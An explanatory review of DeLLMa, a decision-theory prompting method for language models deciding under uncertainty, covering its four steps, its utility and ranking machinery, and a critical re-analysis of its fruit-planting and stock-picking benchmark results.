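# DeLLMa: A Decision-Theory Framework for Language Models Deciding Under Uncertainty

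## What problem was DeLLMa built to solve?

DeLLMa, short for "Decision-making Large Language Model assistant", is a method for choosing between options when important facts are unknown. It uses a large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to list the unknowns, forecast them and rank imagined outcomes. An ordinary program then works out which option has the best average result. Ollie Liu, Deqing Fu, Dani Yogatama and Willie Neiswanger developed the method at the University of Southern California (USC). The project website, *DeLLMa* (2025), gives the pronunciation as "dilemma".

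Liu, Fu and two colleagues posted the first version of *DeLLMa* (2024) on 4 February 2024 and last revised it that October. The published version, *DeLLMa* (2025), appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, as a "spotlight", a distinction given to a small share of accepted papers.

DeLLMa was built for single high-stakes decisions, such as what a farmer should plant next year or which stock an investor should buy. Earlier researchers had mostly used language models for long sequences of decisions in which one bad choice does little harm. Liu and colleagues wanted the model to make better choices. They also wanted people to be able to see why it made a choice and check how good the choice was, which they call human auditability.

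### Actions, states and utility

DeLLMa uses the vocabulary of decision theory, the study of rational choice in economics, statistics and philosophy. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) introduce it in their conference slides, also titled *DeLLMa*, with the example of a homeowner who has $100 and can spend it on fire insurance that pays out $100,000.

The homeowner can choose between two actions, insuring and not insuring. There are two possible states, fire and no fire. A state is a full description of the unknown facts that affect how an action turns out, and the homeowner has to act before learning which state is true. Combining each action with each state gives four state-action pairs. A utility function assigns each pair a number, which is higher for outcomes the decision maker prefers.

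The slides put the chance of fire at 5% and assign these utilities:

| Action | Fire (5%) | No fire (95%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insure | −400,000 | 500,000 | 455,000 |
| Do not insure | −499,900 | 500,100 | 450,100 |

The numbers fit a rule in which keeping the house counts as 500,000, losing it counts as −500,000, and each dollar of cash in hand adds 1. Expected utility is the average utility of an action over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. For insuring, it is 0.05 × (−400,000) + 0.95 × 500,000 = 455,000. For not insuring, it is 0.05 × (−499,900) + 0.95 × 500,100 = 450,100, so insuring is better by 4,900.

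The value of the house doesn't affect the comparison, because buying insurance doesn't change whether the house burns. The comparison depends on the probability of fire, and at this very low premium, insurance pays off on average whenever that probability exceeds one in a thousand. Nineteen times out of twenty there is no fire, and an owner who bought the policy ends up $100 poorer than one who did not. Buying it was still the better decision. A good decision can lead to a worse result than the alternative would have, as it does in some of the crop examples below.

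In general form, Liu and colleagues write the expected utility of an action as

$$U_C(a) = \sum_{\theta \in \Theta} \pi(\theta \mid C)\, U(\theta, a)$$

Here *a* is an action, *θ* is a state in the set *Θ* of possible states, *C* is the available background information, *π(θ | C)* is the probability of the state given that information, and *U(θ, a)* is the utility of taking action *a* in state *θ*. The rule is to choose the action with the highest total.

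Once the table exists, any spreadsheet can apply the rule, but people who bring a decision to a chatbot rarely have one. In the setting that Liu and colleagues study, the user supplies a goal, a list of actions and some context, perhaps a few pages of a market report. Nobody has listed the possible states, assigned them probabilities or said how much better one outcome is than another. If the model simply names an option, it has either done these steps without showing them or skipped them.

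### Three ways to ask a model for a decision

Liu and colleagues compared their method with three existing ways of prompting a model, that is, of wording and organising the request.

Zero-shot prompting is the simplest approach. The model receives the goal, the actions and the context, and answers directly. The authors set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero.

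Self-consistency runs the same prompt several times and takes the majority answer. The authors raised the temperature to 0.5 so that the answers could vary, and collected five. The idea is that correct answers, reached by several routes, will outnumber the model's occasional mistakes.

Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. No standard version existed for decisions, so Liu and colleagues designed one around decision theory. They asked the model which unknown factors would affect the choice, then how likely each possibility was, and then asked for a final decision with its earlier answers in the prompt. This baseline is the closest to DeLLMa because the model names the unknowns and gives them rough probabilities. But the model then makes the decision directly, without a program to compute expected utility, and it may ignore the probabilities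 it gave.

### The authors' diagnosis

All three approaches did poorly in tests by Liu and colleagues, and they did worse as the number of options grew. With larger sets, the researchers report, they "often underperform random guessing". The first version of the paper had "consistently" instead of "often".

The authors' explanation is that the model's decisions "echo the sentiments presented in context". If a report is positive about grapes, for example, the model recommends grapes. They add that the models fail to reason through what-if scenarios, such as the drought ending or a price that rose last year falling back. In their view, neither repeated sampling nor a written list of probabilities does much to fix this.

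In the slides, Liu and colleagues call language models "reasonable" forecasters and powerful common-sense reasoners, and they think a chat interface is easier for most people to use than statistical software. But they describe the models as weak at acting on a forecast. They attribute this to models being too "good" at in-context learning, meaning that they pick up whatever pattern the supplied text contains, and to their inability to reason with chance.

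Neiswanger, an assistant professor of computer science at USC, discussed the problem in a July 2025 interview for the university's news site, Will Kwong's *What happens when artificial intelligence faces the human problem of uncertainty?* He said current systems struggle to balance the evidence, the likelihood of different outcomes and the user's preferences. Human experts can express degrees of confidence and admit the limits of what they know, but language models typically answer "with apparent confidence" whether they are drawing on a well-established pattern or guessing beyond the data.

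The complaint about overconfidence is separate from the one about echoing, because a model could echo a report with little confidence or confidently ignore it. The self-consistency runs offer some support for the overconfidence complaint. In preliminary trials, Liu and colleagues found that all the sampled answers often agreed, even at temperatures well above 0.5, and a majority vote can't correct much when every answer is the same. Agreement alone doesn't show overconfidence, though, since a reliably correct model would also give the same answer repeatedly. It is a problem only when the answers are wrong.

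### Three wrong answers about fruit

Liu and colleagues present three cases in which zero-shot prompting failed and DeLLMa succeeded. They chose these from 120 farming problems as illustrations, so the cases can show what kind of mistake occurs but not how often. The model was a November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. It is several generations behind the models of late 2026, so the cases don't show how those newer models decide.

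In each case, a California farmer with ten acres asks which of two fruits to plant. The prompt contains a summary of a September 2021 market report from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and each fruit's current price and yield in California. The farmer asks about profit, but the prompt gives no costs, and the authors count the fruit with the higher revenue per acre (price times yield) in the following year as the right answer.

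The next table shows these sums redone by multiplying the figures in the prompts, along with the same sums for the following year. The following year's figures come from USDA's *Pacific Region Noncitrus Fruit & Nut* (2023) for avocados, grapes, pears and apples, and from USDA's *Citrus Fruits 2023 Summary* (2023) for the 2021–22 lemon and grapefruit season.

| Choice | GPT-4's answer | Revenue per acre from the prompt | Revenue per acre the following year |
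|---|---|---|---|
| Avocado or grape | Grape | $6,974 or $6,283 | $10,414 or $6,650 |
| Lemon or pear | Lemon | $9,972 or $8,814 | $7,706 or $10,944 |
| Apple or grapefruit | Grapefruit | $4,636 or $11,119 | $5,406 or $4,316 |

The avocado case is an odd choice for the DeLLMa slides because the farmer needed only multiplication to get it right, not a forecast or a what-if scenario. GPT-4 wrote that avocados fetch more per ton but that the "significantly higher yield" of grapes made them more profitable per acre. This is false on the figures it was given. Avocados yield 2.87 tons an acre at $2,430 a ton and grapes yield 6.92 tons at $908, so avocados bring in about $690 more per acre.

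GPT-4 also drew on the report, calling grapes "a resilient crop" because the report forecast a larger harvest despite drought, and avocados a higher risk because wildfires and water restrictions had cut production. So the paper's diagnosis isn't wrong about this response. But the report's tone was an additional reason, given after an arithmetic claim had already led GPT-4 to the wrong choice. The example is therefore weak evidence that models can't handle uncertainty.

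DeLLMa's right answer in the same case has a similar flaw. The method has GPT-4 rank imagined scenarios and explain the ranking. The explanation for the top-ranked one leans on the higher price per ton of avocados and never multiplies it by the yield, which is the zero-shot mistake turned around. It also credits avocados with an increase in yield and, one sentence later, with a decrease. (The scenario specified a decrease.)

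The choice between lemons and pears supports the paper's argument much better. Here GPT-4 did multiply price by yield, and correctly found that 428 boxes of lemons an acre at $23.30 a box would bring in more than 15.6 tons of pears at $565 a ton. It then noted that lemon production was at a five-year low and that prices had risen 7%, and suggested that revenue could climb further "if the trend continues". But a small crop is often the reason for a high price. A careful adviser would have asked what happens to the price when the harvest recovers, the kind of question Liu and colleagues say the model neglects. The next season, the lemon yield rose to 494 boxes an acre and the price fell by a third, to $15.60. Pears rose in both price and yield, and brought in more than lemons.

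Even so, it's hard to call choosing lemons a bad decision based on that result. Lemons were ahead by more than $1,100 an acre when the farmer had to choose, and whether sensible probabilities would have erased that lead is a matter of judgment. GPT-4's reasoning had a flaw, but a single year's outcome can't show that the flaw changed the answer, just as a year without a fire doesn't show that the homeowner should have skipped the insurance.

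Liu and colleagues fault GPT-4 for assuming that a high grapefruit price, which followed extreme weather, would last. The criticism is fair, but grapefruit revenue was well over twice apple revenue. A farmer who expected apple revenue to hold steady would have had to expect grapefruit revenue to fall by about 58% before apples became the better choice. It fell by 61%. A model that carefully weighed every scenario might still have recommended grapefruit, and the test would still have marked it wrong.

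The two citrus results also depend on which price is used. For lemons and grapefruit, the prompts use the "on-tree" price, which USDA calculates by subtracting picking and hauling costs. For pears and apples, USDA lists only a single price per ton, with no on-tree figure, so the comparison may put citrus at a disadvantage. At the packinghouse-door price, which includes those costs, lemons would have brought in about $10,878 an acre in 2021–22, about the same as pears. Grapefruit would have brought in about $5,859, more than apples, which would have made GPT-4's answer correct.

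## How does DeLLMa reach a decision?

DeLLMa works in four steps. The language model makes the judgments in the first three, and ordinary programs do the sampling and the arithmetic.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a California farmer choosing between ten acres of apples and ten acres of avocados. At the prices and yields in the prompt, avocados bring in about 50% more per acre, and they also brought in more the following year, so this is another case in which multiplying price by yield would have given the right answer.

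### Listing the unknowns

First, the model names *k* factors that could affect the user's goal and gives each one *ℓ* possible values. A state assigns one value to each factor, so there are *ℓ^k* possible states.

The apple and avocado problem has six factors: the climate, supply chain disruptions, and the change in price and in yield for each fruit. Each factor has three values. For the climate, they are continued drought, mild improvement and significant improvement. The six factors together give 3^6 = 729 states. With all seven fruits in the farming tests, there are 16 factors and 3^16 states, about 43 million.

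In those tests the model did less of this step than the general description suggests. The published prompt already contains the 16 factors, and GPT-4 only had to supply the values and rate them. GPT-4 had listed five influences while summarising the market report. Its top two, weather and supply chains, match factors in the prompt. The other three (demand, pests and diseases, and changing tastes) can enter only through prices and yields. Liu and colleagues combined listing and forecasting in one prompt, and they suggest that later versions could separate the two and have the model search documents for relevant unknowns.

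The values are also coarse. "Increase" covers both a 2% price rise and a 60% one. Apple revenue would have to grow by half to match current avocado revenue, but a state in which the apple price rises doesn't specify whether revenue grows that much. DeLLMa found that fewer than five values per factor were enough in practice.

### Turning words into probabilities

In the second step, the model rates the likelihood of each value as "very likely", "likely", "somewhat likely", "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and a program converts these ratings into numbers from 6 down to 1. Both the first version of the paper and the slides by Liu and colleagues use this scale. The program then divides each number by the total for its factor, so that each factor's probabilities add up to 1.

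GPT-4 rated continued drought "very likely", mild improvement "somewhat likely" and significant improvement "unlikely". DeLLMa converts these ratings to scores of 6, 4 and 2, then divides each by their total, 12, to get probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The next table shows the same conversion for all six factors.

| Factor | Values and GPT-4's ratings as numbers | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Continued drought 6, mild improvement 4, significant improvement 2 | 50%, 33%, 17% |
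| Supply chain disruptions | Minor 4, moderate 5, severe 3 | 33%, 42%, 25% |
| Apple price | Up 4, unchanged 5, down 3 | 33%, 42%, 25% |
| Apple yield | Up 3, unchanged 5, down 4 | 25%, 42%, 33% |
| Avocado price | Up 5, unchanged 4, down 2 | 45%, 36%, 18% |
| Avocado yield | Up 2, unchanged 4, down 5 | 18%, 36%, 45% |

A "very likely" drought thus gets a probability of only 50%, which is lower than most people would take the phrase to mean. When a factor has three possible values, each value's probability must fall between 1/(1+6+6), or about 8%, and 6/(6+1+1), or 75%.

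That is a handicap for rare events with large consequences, which are common in high-stakes decisions. DeLLMa couldn't represent the homeowner's 5% chance of fire, because with only two values, fire and no fire, the lowest probability on the scale is 1/7, or about 14%. Suppose the homeowner had more cash and the policy cost $10,000 instead of $100. By the same utility rule, insurance would then be worth buying only if the chance of fire exceeded 10%, so DeLLMa would favor buying it even though the true chance is 5%.

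Liu and colleagues defend the scale as simple and say it worked well in their tests. They note that other researchers have successfully converted verbal ratings into numbers. They also designed the forecasting step so that others could replace it without rebuilding the rest. A version that asked the model for percentages directly would remove the limits, but it would depend on how good those percentages were.

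To get the probability of a whole state, the program multiplies the probabilities of its values:

$$\pi^{\text{LLM}}(\theta \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i(f_i \mid C)$$

Here *f_i* is the value of factor *i* in state *θ*, and *π_i* is the model's forecast for that factor. Even the most probable of the 729 states has a chance of only about 0.75%. (A diagram in the paper shows single states with weights of up to 25%. Six three-value factors can't produce a weight that high on this scale, so it is best to treat those numbers as illustrations.)

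Multiplying in this way assumes that the factors are independent. Liu and colleagues made this assumption "for computational simplicity". With it, the model needs to give only 18 ratings instead of 729 probabilities, or 48 instead of 43 million when all seven fruits are considered.

But price and yield usually move in opposite directions, as they did in the lemon example. This affects the average, because

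$$\text{average revenue} = \text{average price} \times \text{average yield} + \text{Cov}(\text{price}, \text{yield})$$

The last term, the covariance, is negative when prices tend to fall as yields rise. Assuming independence sets it to zero, which then overstates a crop's average revenue. This error could change the decision because it probably differs between crops. For example, Mexican imports dominate the US avocado market, so a large California harvest may have little effect on the avocado price.

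Independence also produces odd scenarios. In the second one in the paper's sample prompt, the climate improves significantly, yet both yields fall, and so do both prices. By the ratings above, that state should come up about once in 2,100 draws. Asking the model to rate each price change separately for each yield outcome would help, and would take a still manageable 12 ratings per fruit instead of six.

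### Ranking imagined outcomes

There are too many states to evaluate one by one, so in the third step a program first draws a sample. It builds each state by picking a value for every factor according to the probabilities. In the main tests it drew 64 states. The accuracy of an average depends mainly on the sample size rather than the number of possible states, so 64 draws can be useful even when there are millions of states.

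The program then pairs each state with every action, which gives 128 pairs for two fruits. Using the same states for both fruits makes the comparison fairer. If each fruit had its own 64 states, apples might look better only because they happened to get 28 droughts while avocados got 36. With shared states, both fruits face the same weather and supply problems. Sharing helps less with the other factors, since the price of avocados doesn't affect what an apple grower earns.

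Next, the program shuffles the pairs and cuts them into batches of 32 for the model to rank from best to worst. Liu and colleagues use batches because, when given long lists, the models sometimes left items out or ranked them in the order they appeared. GPT-4 could rank at most 50 items without obvious errors.

In the farming tests, neighbouring batches overlap by 25%. The first batch contains pairs 1 to 32, the second contains pairs 25 to 56, and five batches cover all 128. The eight shared pairs link the rankings of neighbouring batches. Without them, the program would have no direct way to compare the best outcome in one batch with the best in another.

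The authors tested three versions of the method:

- DeLLMa-Pairs uses the full ranking. The top item beats the 31 below it, the next beats 30, and so on, which gives 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 comparisons per batch.
- DeLLMa-Top1 keeps only the 31 comparisons between the top item and the rest. The authors thought this might work better when the model can spot the best outcome but can't reliably order the others.
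- DeLLMa-Naive ranks a single batch of 50 pairs, and each action gets its own states.

More samples and more overlap require more calls to the model. For a choice among four fruits, Liu and colleagues count three calls for DeLLMa-Pairs with 16 states, and ten calls and about 20,600 tokens (short pieces of text) with 64 states. Zero-shot prompting takes one call and about 500 tokens, chain-of-thought three calls, and self-consistency five. These counts appear to leave out the forecast, since DeLLMa-Naive is listed at one call and its ranking alone takes one. Liu and colleagues put the cost of DeLLMa at between 9 and 37 cents per decision.

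The ranking prompt's wording is more worrying than its cost. It asks for the state-action pair that the model would "recommend the farmer to take", but a farmer can choose only the fruit, not the weather. GPT-4's explanations suggest that this caused some confusion. In the choice between apples and grapefruit, GPT-4 justified its top-ranked outcome partly by noting that continued drought was "very likely". The sampling already accounts for likelihood, because likely states are drawn more often, so the ranking should consider only how good each outcome would be if it happened. In the choice between lemons and pears, GPT-4 counted a falling lemon price in favour of planting pears, although the fall wouldn't earn a pear grower anything.

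These mistakes may be less harmful than they seem. Both fruits face the same states, so a bonus for likely states would largely cancel out if the model gave it equally to both. Comparing each fruit with its rival could also lead to the same choice if the model did it consistently. But nothing guarantees that the model does either, and its explanation may not match how it produced the ranking.

### From rankings to utilities

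A program turns the comparisons into utilities with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each state-action pair a score *u* and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ ranks above } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + e^{u_j}}$$

If two pairs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of ranking higher. A pair with a 1-point lead has a 73% chance, and a pair with a 2-point lead has an 88% chance. The program searches for the scores that best fit the comparisons, and DeLLMa uses those scores as utilities.

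The formula works best with repeated comparisons that sometimes disagree, as in a chess league where the stronger player occasionally loses. A single ranking contains no disagreements. Its top item beats everything else, so raising that item's score always improves the fit, and the best-fitting score is infinite. Overlapping batches can disagree about the pairs they share, but each overlap contains only eight. The code that Liu and colleagues released has an adjustable setting, called regularisation, that limits how far apart the scores can get. The gaps between utilities therefore depend on both this setting and the model's judgments.

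The gaps between scores also don't have to match differences in money. Suppose, using made-up figures, that apples earn $6,000 an acre in each of three equally likely states, while avocados earn $5,000 in two of them and $12,000 in the third. Avocados average $7,333, so they are the better choice for a farmer who wants the most revenue. But in a ranking of the six outcomes, avocados come first, fifth and sixth, while apples come second, third and fourth. Scores based only on this order will tend to favour apples, because the ranking doesn't show that first place is worth twice as much as second.

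Expected-utility theory requires utilities that show how much better one outcome is than another. If one outcome's utility is halfway between those of two others, the decision maker should be equally happy to get it for certain or to toss a coin between the other two. In DeLLMa, neither the model nor the user judges such gambles. The method instead uses Bradley-Terry scores, which measure how consistently one outcome ranks above others. These scores may be a fair substitute if the model mixes up outcomes of similar value but rarely mixes up very different ones. However, with few repeated comparisons, the method has little chance of detecting this pattern.

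Liu and colleagues chose rankings because it is hard to write down a utility function that suits every user and goal. This is a good reason when someone is weighing, say, salary against free time, but it is less convincing for the farmer, because they define the right answer as price times yield. If the states contained numbers instead of words like "increase", a program could calculate the revenue of each outcome and skip the ranking. Someone could make this change without abandoning the approach, since Liu and colleagues describe the current version as a simple first demonstration and say that each part "can be extended or made more sophisticated".

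### Choosing the crop

In the last step, a program averages the utilities of each action over the sampled states and picks the action with the highest average:

$$U_C(a) \approx \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{\theta \in S} U(\theta, a), \qquad a^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a \in \mathcal{A}} U_C(a)$$

*S* is the set of sampled states, *|S|* is their number, *𝒜* is the set of actions, and *a\** is the final choice. This average estimates the expected utility in the earlier formula. It needs no probability weights because more probable states appear more often in the sample.

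The next table shows the calculation with four states and invented scores.

| Sampled state | Apples | Avocados |
|---|---|---|
| Drought continues, avocado price rises | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Drought continues, prices don't change | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Climate improves a little, avocado price rises | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Climate improves a lot, apple price and yield rise, avocado price falls | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.50 |

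Avocados have the higher average, so DeLLMa would recommend them.

The released code adds a step that can change the decision. According to the instructions from Liu and colleagues, the code passes the scores through a softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and then rescales the results to add up to 1. One option applies the softmax to all the state-action pairs together. With the invented scores, the averages become 0.16 for apples and 0.09 for avocados, so DeLLMa chooses apples. The softmax widens the gaps between high scores, which gives a lot of weight to the single state in which apples do very well.

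Another setting controls how strongly the softmax stretches the scores, and dividing every score by 5 beforehand puts avocados back in first place. In expected-utility theory, adding a constant to all utilities or multiplying them by a positive number does not change which action ranks first. Stretching one end of the scale can change the ranking, because it alters how much risk the decision maker appears willing to take. In a close case, the recommendation can therefore depend on a setting that the farmer never sees.

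The program also considers only the actions on the user's list. A cautious farmer might plant five acres of each fruit, but Liu and colleagues leave such mixtures to future work. They warn that the method handles only a small number of states and actions, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. They say this may rule out problems in which one decision leads to another.

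## How much did DeLLMa improve decisions, and how strong are the tests?

With GPT-4, DeLLMa picked the best fruit in 73.3% of problems and the best stock in 64.2%. Without DeLLMa, the same model did about as well as random guessing. The gain is large, but the tests cover only one year of fruit revenue and one month of stock prices.

### One harvest and one month of trading

The farming examples above come from the fruit test, in which the options for 2022 are apples, avocados, grapes, grapefruit, lemons, peaches and pears. Liu and colleagues made 120 problems, one for each set of two or more of these fruits. They had each model condense the 8,721-word USDA report from September 2021 to under 700 words, then checked the summaries for errors.

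The stock test has the same design and uses AMD, Disney, GameStop, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. An investor buys one of them on 1 December 2023 and sells it on 29 December. The model gets 24 monthly prices for each, ending in November 2023, but no news or company reports.

Only the best option counts as correct, so a nearly optimal choice scores the same as a terrible one. For example, choosing avocados over pears would have reduced the farmer's revenue by only 5% but still have counted as a failure. Liu and colleagues also measured what share of the best possible revenue each method captured. DeLLMa-Pairs and DeLLMa-Top1 also scored highest on this measure, regardless of the number of fruits.

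### The scores

Liu and colleagues show the GPT-4 baselines only in charts. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for the same version of GPT-4 on the same problems, and for its own rival method. The next table combines the two papers' numbers.

| Model and method | Fruit | Stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing (average) | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 27.5% | 27.5% |
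| GPT-4, self-consistency | 27.5% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought | 38.3% | 23.3% |
| o1-preview, zero-shot | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4, DeLLMa-Pairs | 70.0% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4, DeLLMa-Top1 | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4, DeLLMa's best reported scores | 73.3% | 64.2% |

The paper's headline claim is "up to a 40% increase in accuracy over competing methods". This has to mean percentage points, because DeLLMa-Pairs beat zero-shot prompting on fruit by 42.5 points, a relative increase of about 155%. On stocks, DeLLMa-Top1 beat chain-of-thought by 39 points. Liu and colleagues made the claim in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so the exact 40-point gap between 73.3% and o1-preview's 33.3% is a coincidence. The competing methods were the GPT-4 baselines. The gain on fruit over the best of them, chain-of-thought, was 32 points.

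OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason at length before answering, so its poor scores suggest that extra reasoning alone wasn't enough for these problems. Running o1-preview cost about 21 cents per problem, within DeLLMa's range of 9 to 37 cents. The comparison isn't quite even, because Liu and colleagues compared DeLLMa's best results with o1-preview's results from a single plain prompt. They also didn't report running DeLLMa on o1-preview, which would have shown whether the method still helps a stronger reasoner.

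DeLLMa also beat zero-shot prompting on the fruit decisions when both methods used Anthropic's Claude 3 or Google's Gemini 1.5. Using 16 sampled states instead of 64, DeLLMa scored 40.8% with Claude 3, 47.5% with Gemini 1.5 and 60.0% with GPT-4.

DeLLMa-Top1 did better than DeLLMa-Pairs on stocks. Liu and colleagues suggest that fully ranking such volatile options adds noise, but in Chen and colleagues' figures the difference is one problem out of 120, which is too small to need an explanation.

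### Do the forecasts matter?

Liu and colleagues tested how much the forecasts contribute by damaging them in three ways and rerunning the fruit test with 16 states.

| Forecast | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 60.0% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| Equal probabilities for all values | 58.3% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| One factor removed at random | 55.0% | 34.2% | 42.5% |
| Irrelevant or redundant factors added | 56.7% | 35.8% | 45.8% |

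The model's own forecast did best each time, but it beat equal probabilities by only two problems out of 120 for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, compared with ten for Claude 3. Liu and colleagues read the GPT-4 and Gemini results as a sign that DeLLMa is robust to poor forecasts. But these results are also a problem for a method meant to help models reason with probabilities, because most of GPT-4's gain must come from some part of DeLLMa other than the forecasts. The most likely source is the side-by-side comparison of imagined outcomes.

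One reason may be that DeLLMa's rating scale had kept the forecasts fairly close to equal probabilities to begin with.

The researchers also checked the forecasts against what happened to each factor. They report two measures, and lower is better for both. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Negative log-likelihood penalises giving a low probability to what happened.

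| Measure | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.062 | 0.142 | 0.064 |
| Same, with outcomes picked at random | 0.135 ± 0.092 | 0.157 ± 0.084 | 0.113 ± 0.083 |
| Same, with equal probabilities | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.09 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are much better than the baselines, but the results only weakly support this. All three models' errors are within one standard deviation of the average for random outcomes, so a forecast with no skill could easily have scored as well.

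The 0.333 for equal probabilities is also puzzling. Exactly one of a factor's three values comes true, so giving each value a one-third chance is perfectly calibrated if all three values count. The negative log-likelihood is a fairer comparison. Equal probabilities would score ln 3, or about 1.10, assuming natural logarithms. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 scored almost exactly the same, and Claude 3 did worse. This fits the finding that replacing GPT-4's forecasts hardly changed its decisions.

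### Do people agree with the rankings?

The ranking step is harder to check because there is no recorded outcome to compare it with. Liu and colleagues and five outside volunteers compared pairs of imagined outcomes, producing 412 annotations that recorded either a preference or uncertainty. GPT-4 matched these annotations 68.4% of the time, Gemini 1.5 65.7% and Claude 3 65.3%. The annotators agreed with one another 67.0% of the time (± 6.3 points).

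The models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but not closely in either case. If two annotators make mistakes independently and each is right about 79% of the time, they would be expected to agree 67% of the time. Some of the disagreement is probably because the scenarios don't give the size of any change in price or yield.

The human agreement figure also depends on who the annotators were. In the October 2024 version, Liu and colleagues were the only annotators. They reported 77.5% agreement among themselves and roughly 65% to 70% with the models, so by that measure the models did fall short of people.

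### What 120 problems are worth

A single ranking of seven fruits by 2022 revenue determines the answers to all 120 fruit problems, so they aren't separate tests. The problems cover every possible set of two or more fruits. The top fruit is the right answer in all 63 problems that include it, the second fruit in 31, and the next four in 15, 7, 3 and 1. An otherwise correct ranking that swapped the top two fruits would miss the 32 problems that include both and score 73.3%, the same as DeLLMa.

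Guessing separately on each problem gives an average score of

$$\frac{1}{120}\left(\frac{21}{2}+\frac{35}{3}+\frac{35}{4}+\frac{21}{5}+\frac{7}{6}+\frac{1}{7}\right) \approx 30.4\%$$

Someone who knew only which fruit was best, and guessed whenever it wasn't on the list, would average 68.6%.

Suppose someone ranks the fruits at random and always picks the highest-ranked one in each problem. Of the 5,040 possible rankings, 204 (about one in 25) would score 73.3% or more. On stocks, about one in 11 rankings would reach 64.2%. The chance of doing both is about one in 270, so luck alone is unlikely to explain DeLLMa's results, though these odds are only a rough guide because DeLLMa doesn't follow a fixed ranking. But if the 120 problems were unrelated, a guesser would almost never reach 73.3%. A few more years of harvests would have added much more evidence than more combinations of the same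 fruits.

The same arithmetic makes the baselines' poor scores less surprising. More than half of all random rankings score 27.5% or less, so a model that consistently ranks the wrong options highly can easily do worse than guessing.

Chen and colleagues break the GPT-4 scores down by the number of options:

| Options | Problems | Guessing | Fruit, zero-shot | Fruit, DeLLMa-Pairs | Stocks, zero-shot | Stocks, DeLLMa-Pairs |
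|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 50% | 62% | 90% | 57% | 67% |
| 3 | 35 | 33% | 40% | 77% | 40% | 51% |
| 4 | 35 | 25% | 17% | 60% | 14% | 63% |
| 5 | 21 | 20% | 0% | 76% | 10% | 62% |
| 6 | 7 | 17% | 0% | 14% | 0% | 86% |
| 7 | 1 | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The zero-shot scores fit the claim that the baselines often do worse than guessing on larger sets. On fruit, chain-of-thought's accuracy fell more slowly, to 31% on sets of four and 19% on sets of five, but it too got none of the larger sets right.

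A very simple rule produces the same decline as options are added, so the model's decline may not mean that more options confuse it. The rule multiplies each fruit's price this year by its yield and picks the fruit with the highest result. The USDA figures given earlier cover every fruit except peaches, which leaves 57 problems to check. Of those six fruits, grapefruit had the highest revenue before the decision and the lowest the year after, so the rule fails whenever grapefruit is an option. It picks correctly in 8 of 15 pairs, 5 of 20 sets of three, 1 of 15 sets of four and none of the 7 larger sets.

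The rule does worse on larger sets only because they are more likely to include grapefruit. GPT-4 may have had the same problem, though it sometimes multiplied incorrectly. The fruit test covered a year in which the previous leader's revenue collapsed, which penalised any method that assumed recent revenue would continue. In a steadier year, zero-shot prompting might have looked much better and DeLLMa's advantage might have been smaller.

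DeLLMa's results on larger sets are erratic. It solved 16 of the 21 problems with five fruits but only one of the seven with six. No fixed ranking of the fruits could produce both results, so DeLLMa must have ranked some fruits differently depending on what else was on the list. On stocks it solved six of the seven problems with six options. With only seven six-option problems for each task, and most of the options shared between them, these tests can't establish whether the method works on long lists.

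Liu and colleagues also used the same 120 fruit problems to study DeLLMa's settings and to report its best score. Accuracy rose from 60.0% with 16 states to 73.3% with 64. The choice of 64 raises little suspicion, since it was the largest number they tried and larger samples should give better averages, but they had no separate problems on which to confirm the result.

Some of the answers may also have been in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI said this version's data ran until April 2023, after the 2022 harvest. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in the stock test by using a month after the model's release. Leaked answers probably don't explain DeLLMa's lead on fruit, because GPT-4 did so badly when asked directly, but a test on later harvests would have ruled them out.

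### A rival's re-test

Chen and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign made the most direct outside comparison with their method, DecisionFlow. In DecisionFlow, a model lists each option's attributes, scores them, drops the less important ones, and picks the option with the highest total. With GPT-4, it scored 74.5% on fruit and 65.6% on stocks, only about one point above DeLLMa's best score on each. *PlanU* (2025) covers tasks with several steps, where DeLLMa's accuracy fell as the number of steps grew.

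The results with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, are much worse for DeLLMa. On fruit, DeLLMa-Pairs scored 27.5% and DeLLMa-Top1 44.2%, while zero-shot prompting scored 50.8%. On stocks, DeLLMa-Pairs scored 34.2%, somewhat above zero-shot prompting and DeLLMa-Top1, which both scored 26.7%.

Chen and colleagues took DeLLMa's GPT-4 scores from the original paper, but that paper has none for GPT-4o. They presumably ran the GPT-4o tests themselves, though they don't say so or describe the settings. If they used few states or a setup that suited GPT-4o badly, the scores would understate what DeLLMa can do. If the runs were sound, a modest change of model was enough to remove DeLLMa's benefit on the fruit decisions. The published details aren't enough to tell which is right.

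The DecisionFlow tables also contain errors. The main table gives GPT-4o with chain-of-thought 56.7% on fruit, while the appendix gives 31.7% and repeats the same row for stocks. The appendix also gives DecisionFlow 60% on the single problem with seven fruits, which is impossible with the three runs the paper describes. The GPT-4 rows for DeLLMa and the baselines are more reliable, at least in their arithmetic, because the scores for each number of options add up to the totals in the main table.

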